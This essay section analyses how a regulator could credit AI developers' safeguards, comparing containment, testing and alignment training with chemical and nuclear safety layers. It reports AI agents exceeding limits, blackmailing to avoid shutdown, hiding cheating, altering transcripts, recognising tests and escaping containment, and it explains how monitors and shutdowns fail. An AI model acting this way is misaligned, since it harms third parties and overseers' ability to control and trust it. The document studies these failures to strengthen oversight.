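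Companies have so far tended to err on the side of caution. In May 2025, Anthropic treated a model as having reached a biological risk threshold without being sure it had, and OpenAI did the same later that year with GPT-5. A charge on unmitigated risk would penalize that caution. A developer that now adds safeguards as a precaution would have a reason to argue that its model was never dangerous, and the evidence would often be too weak to prove it wrong.

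### Who can test

A regulator would need testers the developer does not control. AISI is an obvious candidate, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on companies' goodwill, which proved fragile in September 2026.

Jones (2026) reported on September 9, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit it.

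Later that month, just after Anthropic and OpenAI had launched new models, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep such models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior official described this as standing policy for American companies' new frontier models.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an October 11 report that the administration had dropped its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the length of the hold at 17 days. The day after that report, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access. Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) reports that when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on others'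 technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A charge could make testing depend less on developers' goodwill. The regulator could bill a developer for the full unmitigated risk of any model that an approved tester has not examined, leaving the developer to choose between allowing the test and paying. This would have given Anthropic a financial reason to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing. It would have worked less well during the 17 days, when a developer might have lost its credit because it complied with a request from its own government. The rule would need several approved testers in different countries, or a provisional credit while a test is pending.

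AISI has continued to test leading models since the dispute. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, describes attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results help establish the unmitigated risk, but AISI notes that they do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Crediting the safeguards would require a second set of tests, with them switched on, to measure the difference.

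Such tests also carry risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During such a pause, a regulator would have to decide whether developers keep their old credits, even as new jailbreaks make those credits less accurate.

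## Safeguards against the model's own misbehavior

A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026, mostly in tests run by companies and governments. Developers try to prevent this with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as they intend. They also use containment to limit the damage if the training fails, by restricting the model's network access, monitoring what it does and stopping it if necessary.

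### Testing a model that may recognize the test

A regulator can roughly judge a safeguard against misuse by how long a red team takes to break it. This measure doesn't work for the model's own misbehavior, which involves no outside attacker. Testers instead put the model in invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior and count how often it misbehaves. The count is too low if the model behaves better in tests than in real use.

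*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal activity that they thought represented this suspicion. The model mentioned tests less often, and it took the harmful action in 0 to 5% of scenarios under most settings and up to 8 or 9% under some. Suppressing random activity had neither effect.

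The previous model's misbehavior rate was about 11%. Against that baseline, the new model's rate of 0% on the ordinary test implies that its training removed all of the misbehavior. A rate of 5% would imply a reduction of about 55%, and a rate of 9% a reduction of only about 18%. These figures are rough because interfering with a model's internal activity may change more than its suspicion of tests.

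Researchers at Google DeepMind concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the tests had been measuring the model's awareness of being tested. According to Henry, Anthropic's milder interpretation was that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under either interpretation, a regulator could not assume that the model would behave the same way in real situations, which may not remind it of its principles.

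A model's test score can improve while its real conduct stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognizes 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 95% of tests, the rate will be 0.5%. The regulator would see misbehavior fall by three quarters, although the risk had not changed. Tests can also overstate the risk, if a model mistakes a test for a game without consequences and breaks rules it would otherwise follow.

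Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even when the model does not distinguish tests from real use. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, all of them similar to real use.

Asking a model whether it has misbehaved is a weak safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes cyber tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five took forbidden shortcuts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time.

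The unmitigated risk is also harder to define than for misuse. A tester can switch off a filter and measure the risk again, but can't do the same with alignment training, because its effects are spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned. At best, a regulator can compare versions of a model that had different training.

### Training for the test

Researchers at Anthropic made such a comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). An earlier study had found that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To find training that would prevent this, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Without the extra training,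 the average rate was 22%.

The researchers first generated scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of this data brought it to about 1%.

In another dataset, which looked quite different from the test, a *user* faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The last column of the table shows how effective each kind of training would look to a regulator who saw only the test.

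| Extra training | Misbehavior on the test | Apparent effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0% |
| Cases like the test | 15% | 32% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | about 3% | 86% |
| The same, with more data | about 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | about 1% | 95% |

The last two rows would earn the same credit. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits for misbehavior in a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in these audits, while the model trained on advice got the best overall score. A developer can therefore earn a credit tied to a known test without reducing the wider risk. Training on cases like the test could even make matters worse, because Kutasov and colleagues warn that it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

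Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some training on cases like those in a test for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the test was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its low blackmail rate therefore reflected training on similar cases as well as its tendency to recognize tests.

Crediting the type of training instead of the score would not solve the problem, because a checklist would credit training on ethical advice even if it barely reduced misbehavior. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

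Training against a test sometimes improves a model's behavior beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to improve scores on public benchmarks by developing training methods for ten well-defined problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods also did well on a benchmark the researchers had held back and in longer audits, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

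A regulator could likewise keep some tests secret and base the credit on those. That would prevent developers from training for the exact test, but the model might still recognize that it was being tested. The regulator would also have to keep writing new tests. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, researchers using new scenarios found models altering records and hiding code changes.

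Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is cautious about how broadly any of this training works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is less hopeful than *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier, but the two are compatible. The advice data beat the alternatives in experiments on an older model, but it may still be unreliable in general.

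The team is also developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense, but they are becoming more necessary because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A credit for monitoring written reasoning should therefore probably lapse with each new model until somebody retests the monitor.

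An unreliable monitor can still deserve some credit, as long as it catches some of what the other safeguards miss.

### Containment failures in 2026

Containment should be easier to credit, because an engineer can inspect a network connection or a shutdown system. But in several incidents in 2026, a safeguard that someone was relying on was missing, switched off or broken.

In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's finding that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

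The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests happened the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. It was relying mainly on the models' alignment training to keep them on task. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

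In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had been narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the behavior had begun three days earlier.

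AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. Internet access now needs a specific justification. Along with the real-time monitoring, AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had believed that some of its models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environments connected. This was a clear common-cause failure, because one mistaken assumption removed the same protection from several tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find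 the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

On October 9, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers less severe cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models got around access restrictions and in one case submitted a sensitive form. The company said the real-world impact was minimal.

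Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the safeguard was a list of instructions that told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police marked the tip, dated July 18, as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

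OpenAI's containment failed again on September 20, when an internal research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from a Beijing business newspaper, adds that the training process already penalized this kind of escape.

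OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It added blocks at two layers and abandoned the training run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reports that frontier training now has no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

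### The credit a month earlier

In June 2026, a regulator would probably have given all three organizations a generous credit for containment. AISI considered its arrangements acceptable and knew of no incident that suggested otherwise. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be offline, which would justify a credit of nearly 100% against harm to outsiders, but some were misconfigured, and for those the correct credit for this safeguard was zero.

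By August, a regulator would have known about the Hugging Face breach but also about OpenAI's response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that month, described work to strengthen the company's monitoring, alignment and containment. Suppose the regulator estimated that the monitor would catch 95% of escapes and that the shutdown would work 95% of the time after an alert. Together, they would stop about 90% of escapes, which looks like a good basis for a credit.

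A monitor and a shutdown system both have to work, so their combined reliability is calculated differently from that of two independent filters, where the second can catch what the first misses. On September 20 the monitor worked, but the automatic shutdown did not. The eventual manual stop could help only against harm that takes longer than two and a half hours.

A regulator could test a shutdown system by ordering drills without warning. Such drills are closer to a simple measure, like the number of hours a red team worked, than anything available for alignment training. The regulator would need about 60 successful drills in a row, under conditions resembling a real emergency, to be 95% confident that the system works at least 95% of the time. Checking that a supposedly offline environment has no internet connection should be even easier.

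It is less clear how much the incidents should reduce the credit for *alignment training*. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell emphasizes the role of the people who gave the agents their tasks and tools: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent such behavior and still cannot.

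AISI's results give both of them some support. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules, but agents also broke the rules when a permitted solution was available. The model also seems to matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The gap is suggestive, but the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and materials that others had left behind.

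Basing the credit on a developer's incident record would also reward developers for not looking for incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its first search missed a case, and published what it found. A developer that never looked would have a cleaner record and a lower charge. The regulator would need to require such searches and avoid penalizing a developer too heavily for what it finds. Even the transcripts may be unreliable. Henry reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident.

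Nearly all of these incidents happened during training, testing or internal use. A charge that began only when a developer released a model would have missed them.

### Safety cases and paper safety

After its September pause, OpenAI introduced safety cases. Researchers designed the uplift model for misuse for the same kind of structured argument. A safety case could help a regulator because it has to show why the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe. A list of safeguards for AISI's tests would have included sandboxes and security monitoring. A good safety case would also have had to justify the assumption that alignment training would keep the agents within the task, and a reviewer could have asked whether anyone had checked this for the newest models.

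Engineers have used safety cases since 1965, beginning in Britain's nuclear industry. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the practice. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. It records the hazards they identified and how they changed the design in response.

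Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, developers end up arguing that a system is safe because they could not find problems with it. An aircraft maker has to show how its engineering decisions made a crash unlikely, not just report that its test planes did not crash. This criticism matters particularly for a model that can recognize a test, since a failure to find problems may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

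Feakins and colleagues call a safety case "paper safety" when it becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer wanted to conclude. They think a case written after development could easily turn into this, though they describe the testing methods as rigorous and do not accuse AI researchers of intending it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk throughout development is what a proper safety case is for.

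A charge would give developers more reason to claim safeguards that exist only on paper. A developer could write that its test environment has no internet connection, cite the network design and receive a credit, even if a mistake had left a connection open. The regulator should therefore require evidence from the working system, such as the result of a recent attempt to reach the internet from inside it.

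Safety cases are also hard to fit into the charge formula, because a safety case ends in a yes-or-no conclusion and a credit has to be a percentage. A regulator could require an approved safety case for any credit, then use drills and secret tests to set the amount.

The regulator would also need fixed rules so that similar developers pay similar charges. But Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a useful case has to change with the system and its setting. The approval could at least expire whenever a developer trains a more capable model or gives an existing model new access. AISI's arrangements for open internet access would then have been due for review before it tested Mythos 5.

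## Chemical and nuclear plants: fixed credits for safety layers

Chemical engineers had to credit safeguards against rare disasters long before AI developers did. A refinery may run for its whole life without the explosion its safeguards are meant to prevent, so its accident record is little evidence of how well they work. But engineers can count how often a valve sticks or a sensor fails, and they have used such counts to give each safeguard a standard credit. The US nuclear industry tried something similar with the emergency equipment that plants bought after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but it proposed the credit before collecting the failure data.

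### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry's method is called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), experts at a 1997 conference agreed that someone should write a book on it, and the institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published one in 2001.

LOPA takes one scenario at a time, pairing a single cause with a single consequence. The analysts first estimate how many times a year the initiating event, the failure that starts the scenario, will happen. They then list the independent protection layers, each of which could stop the scenario on its own, and give each a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. The rest is multiplication:

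accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

If the result is above the company's limit, the plant needs another layer or a better one. For a charge, a layer's effectiveness is 1 − PFD, so a layer that fails 1 time in 10 earns a 90% credit.

Suppose the system that controls the filling of a fuel tank fails once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An operator who should respond to a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10, and an automatic shutoff fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

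Now suppose that the alarm and the shutoff read the same level sensor, and that this sensor causes half of the shutoff's failures. The sensor fails 1 time in 200, and when it does, neither layer works. The chance that both layers fail rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180, and the tank overflows once in about 1,800 years. The alarm now removes less than half of the risk that the shutoff leaves, instead of cutting it tenfold as it would if the two layers failed independently.

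The risk is even higher if the filling controls also use that sensor, because a stuck reading would start the overflow and disable both layers at once. If stuck readings caused half of the control failures, the tank would overflow about once every 20 years.

LOPA analysts don't usually calculate this overlap. They give credit for only one of the two layers, which in the first case produces an estimate of once in 1,000 years. This overstates the frequency by a factor of nearly two, but analysts don't need to know how often the shared sensor fails. Crediting only one layer is an example of the "conservative rules" that AIChE's *Overview of conditional modifiers* describes LOPA as using to make and combine its estimates.

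### What earns a credit

AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* gives three tests for a safety layer. It must be effective, so that it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the parts of other layers. It must be auditable, so that somebody can check that it is there and works. The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another, and that analysts often make mistakes when judging whether a safeguard qualifies.

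CCPS guidance normally gives no separate credit for training, written procedures, warning signs or routine maintenance. These measures matter because they keep the credited safety layers reliable, but the failure rates for those layers already include their effect. By the same logic, most of the AI mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected would earn no credit on their own.

For layers that qualify, analysts can look up standard values, such as the commonly used ones in the table below. The last two rows refer to safety integrity levels (SILs), the grades that the international standard IEC 61511 sets for automated safety systems in the process industries.

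| Layer | Probability of failure on demand | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who has enough time to respond to an alarm | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 | 90% |
| Pressure relief valve | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| Dike around a tank | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| Dedicated safety system, SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| Dedicated safety system, SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |

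IEC 61511 caps the credit for an ordinary control system at a tenfold reduction in risk, however reliable the company believes it is. When estimating the starting risk, the company also may not assume that its control system will cause trouble less often than about once a decade. Engineers often adjust these systems and operators can override them, so a good record last year is limited evidence of how they will perform next year. A company that wants a larger credit has to design, test and manage the system to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

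Under the cap, a plant whose control system fails 1 time in 50 gets the same credit as one whose system fails 1 time in 10. But the cap limits how much anyone can gain by exaggerating, and the first plant can still get more credit by producing better evidence.

### Credit depends on testing

A shutoff valve may sit unused for years, and if it seizes, nobody will notice until a test or an emergency. Its probability of failure therefore depends on how often somebody tests it. If hidden failures happen at a constant rate λ and tests are T years apart, a failure lasts half an interval on average before a test reveals it. The average probability of failure on demand is then roughly

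PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

If a valve has a failure rate of 0.02 a year, its average probability of failing when needed is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with tests every five years. Testing the same valve every five years instead of every year therefore makes the residual risk five times as high.

The timing of tests can also make layers dependent. If the plant tests two such valves on the same day every five years, both are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. The chance that both fail is then about 0.0033, a third more than the 0.0025 that comes from multiplying the averages. Testing them in different years would reduce that chance at no extra cost.

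The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the yearly test finds only 80% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after 15 years. The average probability of failure is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.038, nearly four times the figure the plant would claim. The faults the test misses account for most of this probability, so testing more often would help little.

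### The Buncefield explosion

On December 11, 2005, a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, puts the spill at 250,000 litres of gasoline. The vapor exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 tanks. Forty people were injured, and nobody died.

The tank had two layers that should have prevented this, a level gauge with alarms and a separate high-level switch that would shut off the flow. Official investigators found that the gauge had stuck, so the control room display showed a level that had stopped rising and the alarms did not sound. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch was useless without a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the people who installed and operated it had not understood this.

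An analyst using standard values might have assumed that the alarms would fail 1 time in 10 and the switch 1 time in 100, for a combined credit of 99.9%. The layers had separate sensors, but the gauge stuck 14 times in little more than three months, far more often than the standard value assumes, and the way people tested the switch could leave it disabled. To find these problems, an auditor would have had to check the maintenance log and the switch itself, as well as the design.

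The estimate of harm was wrong too. Elliott reports that the site's operators had expected an overflow to cause at most a fire inside the wall around the tank, which they had not treated as a major accident. A charge based on that estimate would have been far too low even if the figures for the safety layers had been exactly right.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then reviewed how companies were applying LOPA to fuel tank overfill. The review is research report RR716, listed in HSE's *Buncefield response*. The later *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has an appendix of about 40 pages on using LOPA for the overflow of one type of tank. LOPA's attraction is its simplicity, so the length of this guidance suggests that a table of standard credits still leaves analysts with a lot of judgment to exercise in deciding which layers count.

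### Safeguards that need no power

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoids some of that judgment by ignoring certain safeguards. Its risk management rule requires plants that hold dangerous chemicals to analyze a worst-case release and less extreme "alternative" releases.

For a toxic gas, the worst case starts with the largest amount in any one vessel. The regulation, as published by CustomsMobile, requires the plant to assume that all of it escapes over 10 minutes unless passive mitigation is in place. A tank holding 2,000 pounds of chlorine would release 200 pounds a minute. The plant may count administrative controls that limit how much the tank holds, so a firm rule limiting it to 1,000 pounds would cut the release rate to 100 pounds a minute.

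EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* answers a question from a wastewater plant whose chlorine scrubber was designed to keep any release from reaching a dangerous level offsite. The plant may count the scrubber in an alternative scenario but not in the worst case, where only passive mitigation counts. Passive mitigation is equipment that works "without human, mechanical, or other energy input", such as a dike or a building around the tank. A scrubber presumably doesn't qualify because it needs power.

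The EPA applies the definition strictly. Its *Double wall tanks and "passive mitigation"* says that a tank's second wall does not count as passive mitigation. A refinery asked whether an additive counts if it is always present in the process and substantially reduced the spread of hydrofluoric acid in tests. The EPA's *Acid aerosol reducing additive as passive mitigation* says it does not, although the plant may reflect the additive's presence in the release scenarios in other ways.

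For alternative scenarios, a plant may count active and passive systems only if they can withstand the event that triggered the release and would still work. This separate condition appears in FindLaw's *Alternative release scenario analysis*. For example, a sprinkler gets no credit for an explosion that would break the pipe feeding it.

These rules govern a plant's estimates of harm and don't set a fee. The wastewater plant can't lower its worst-case figure by buying a scrubber, so the figure gives it no reason to buy one. But the figure does give the public an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's claim that a machine will work.

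### Portable pumps and generators after Fukushima

In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing their normal power and cooling water at the same time, as happened at Fukushima. Plants bought portable generators, pumps and air compressors under a program that became known as FLEX.

The order required the equipment but did not require plants to count it in their probabilistic risk assessments, the models that estimate how often a reactor would have a serious accident. EPRI, the industry's research institute, observed that many plants saw an advantage in doing so. Linthicum and Powell explain in *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* that credit for the equipment in these models gives plants extra margin in several regulatory decisions, including how long a safety system may be out of service and how serious the NRC considers an inspection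 finding. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) assumed in a case study of the potential savings that FLEX credit would move each finding down one level of severity.

The reward was therefore mostly regulatory leeway, whereas nuclear insurers offer differences in premiums. Leeway makes an exaggerated credit more dangerous. A plant that uses the credit to run longer with another safety system out of service loses some of the risk reduction, and if the credit is too large, the plant could end up less safe than one that claimed no credit. A developer that used a credit to justify releasing a more capable model would be in a similar position.

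The industry proposed assuming that people would fail to set up the equipment 1 time in 10, that a single set of equipment would fail 1 time in 10, and that a set with a spare would fail 1 time in 100. It called the equipment figures conservative and argued that reliability "should not be a serious concern".

NRC staff disagreed in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015). They wrote that no analysis or data supported the figure for human error, and that setting up the equipment might take several actions that depend on one another. The figure for equipment with a spare seemed to leave out common-cause failure. The staff could accept a single cautious value for limited purposes, such as judging an inspection finding, but not for permanent changes to a plant's license.

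The staff also objected to how the proposal handled bad conditions. It treated extreme weather as unrelated to a plant's need for the equipment, and so unlikely to occur at the same time. The staff pointed out that a flood or storm could both cut the power and make it hard to move a generator across the site. For known bad conditions, the proposal doubled the estimated chance of human error, but the staff thought that might be too little, since delays could make the job impossible.

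The NRC was not against the credit, and Franovich, Weerakkody and colleagues (2018) told the industry in a presentation, *Joint BWROG/PWROG Technical Committee Meetings*, that the agency wanted to encourage safety improvements. They said the remaining obstacles were a lack of operating data and of adequate methods for estimating human error in some of the tasks. EPRI (2017) had called the failure data "extremely limited". Its own effort to collect them was later abandoned, and an owners' group of plant operators took over.

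### What the failure data did to the credit

The NRC audited the group's draft, and its *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) first notes that the draft did not explicitly define failure. Reviewers had counted some generator starts as successes because battery charging cables were available, without clear evidence that the cables would be there in an emergency. The auditors also asked whether every recorded test had involved starting the generator, and whether the generators had powered anything while running. Running without a load can hide faults and make the failure rate look too low. The draft also had no analysis of common-cause failure.

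Even so, the portable equipment performed worse than similar equipment permanently installed in the plants. Portable diesel generators failed to start about three times as often as installed ones and stopped while running about five times as often (Montecalvo, 2020, *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*).

*FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) gives the revised figures, based on pooled reports from 99 plants. Portable diesel generators failed to start in 67 of 1,549 attempts, or about 4.3%, and diesel pumps in 75 of 2,236, or about 3.4%. Generators also stopped 9 times in 937 hours of running, an estimated rate of about 1% per hour. Linthicum and Powell multiply the hourly rates by 24 to get 0.25 for generators and 0.37 for diesel pumps over a day, and call the rates higher than expected.

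The table compares the industry's original figures with what these data imply for a generator that has to start and then run for 24 hours. It assumes a constant hourly rate of stopping, which gives about a 22% chance of stopping within a day, and keeps the original figure of 1 in 10 for human error.

| What can fail | Original figures | With the 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 10% | 25% |
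| Generator and spare, if independent | 1% | 6% |
| One generator, or the people setting it up | 19% | 33% |
| Generator and spare, or the people setting them up | 11% | 16% |

The credit for a generator with a spare would thus fall only slightly, from 89% to 84%, because human error, for which there were still no comparable data, accounts for most of both totals. But if whatever stops one generator always stops its spare too, the credit is only 67%.

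The new figures also have problems. The generators ran for an average of only about 36 minutes per start, so nobody knows whether the hourly rate holds for a whole day. Analysts estimated many of the starts from maintenance schedules instead of counting them. Some failures were probably early faults that plants have since fixed, which would make the figures too pessimistic. Any runs without a load would have the opposite effect.

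The River Bend plant in Louisiana shows why independence was the most worrying assumption. NRC's *FLEX Equipment Design Control, Maintenance, and Testing* (2020) reports that none of the plant's five FLEX generators would run properly in 2019 without the vendor's help. Two, a main generator and its backup, could not have done their job in an emergency. The vendor recommended running the generators every two to four weeks, but the plant had tested them every three to six months. By the formula above, the longer interval alone would at least triple the average probability of failure.

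The following April, operators connected one of the repaired generators to a pump motor, and the generator tripped. All five generators had the wrong breaker settings, which would have stopped three of them from driving their pumps. The other two could still have charged the station's batteries. Weekly starts would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only under a realistic load.

The NRC ordered plants to have the equipment on site, so any safety it added can't be attributed to the credit. Wanting credit did lead the industry to count equipment failures, which is useful in itself, but it also gave plants a reason to count fewer of them. When NRC staff visited plants to see how they keep their risk models up to date, they found failures that engineers had left out without sufficient justification.

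### Rules that could carry over to AI

A regulator could adopt the EPA's condition for alternative scenarios almost unchanged and credit a safeguard only if it would survive the event in question. Filters on a developer's servers would then earn a credit against ordinary misuse but not against theft of the weights. The regulator could apply this rule without estimating how good the filters are.

The independence test also works for AI safeguards, though it is harder to apply. A plant inspector can trace the wiring and find that two safety layers rely on the same sensor, but two classifiers may share a weakness because the same team trained them on the same jailbreaks, which an inspector can't see in a diagram. The safest default would be to count such safeguards as one until somebody has attacked them together.

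A tenfold cap would have helped with containment in 2026 by limiting the credit for Anthropic's supposedly offline test environments to 90% instead of nearly 100%. Even 90% would have been far too much for the misconfigured ones, but on an unmitigated risk of $1 billion the developer would still have paid $100 million, enough to make an inspection worth paying for. As in IEC 61511, a developer could earn more credit by meeting a stricter standard. The regulator would also need to cap the total credit, because three safeguards credited at 90% each would together earn 99.9%, and without a cap a developer could reach that figure by adding cheap layers whose independence nobody can confirm.

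Passive safeguards are rarer in AI. The closest equivalents may be a computer with no network cable, or a model that never learned a dangerous skill. Monitoring, account bans and shutdown systems are all active. A regulator that followed the EPA would calculate one version of the charge without crediting active safeguards, perhaps to decide how much insurance a developer must carry. It would credit all safeguards only in the yearly bill.

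The testing formula suits systems that fail by accident. Suppose software changes break a developer's shutdown system about once a year without anyone noticing. With monthly drills, the system would be broken about 4% of the time, and with quarterly drills about 12%, so the credit could depend on the drill schedule and lapse when the developer misses a drill. To estimate the failure rate, developers would have to pool their data, as the nuclear plants did, and agree in advance on what counts as a failure. There are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear plants, so the data would accumulate slowly.

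### Why failure rates break down against attackers

The formula λT/2 gives the average share of time that a safeguard is broken. This equals the chance of failure on demand only if the demand comes at a random moment, as when a tank overfills at a time unrelated to whether its shutoff valve has seized. The storms in the NRC staff's objection already violate this assumption, and an attacker violates it on purpose by waiting until the safeguard is broken.

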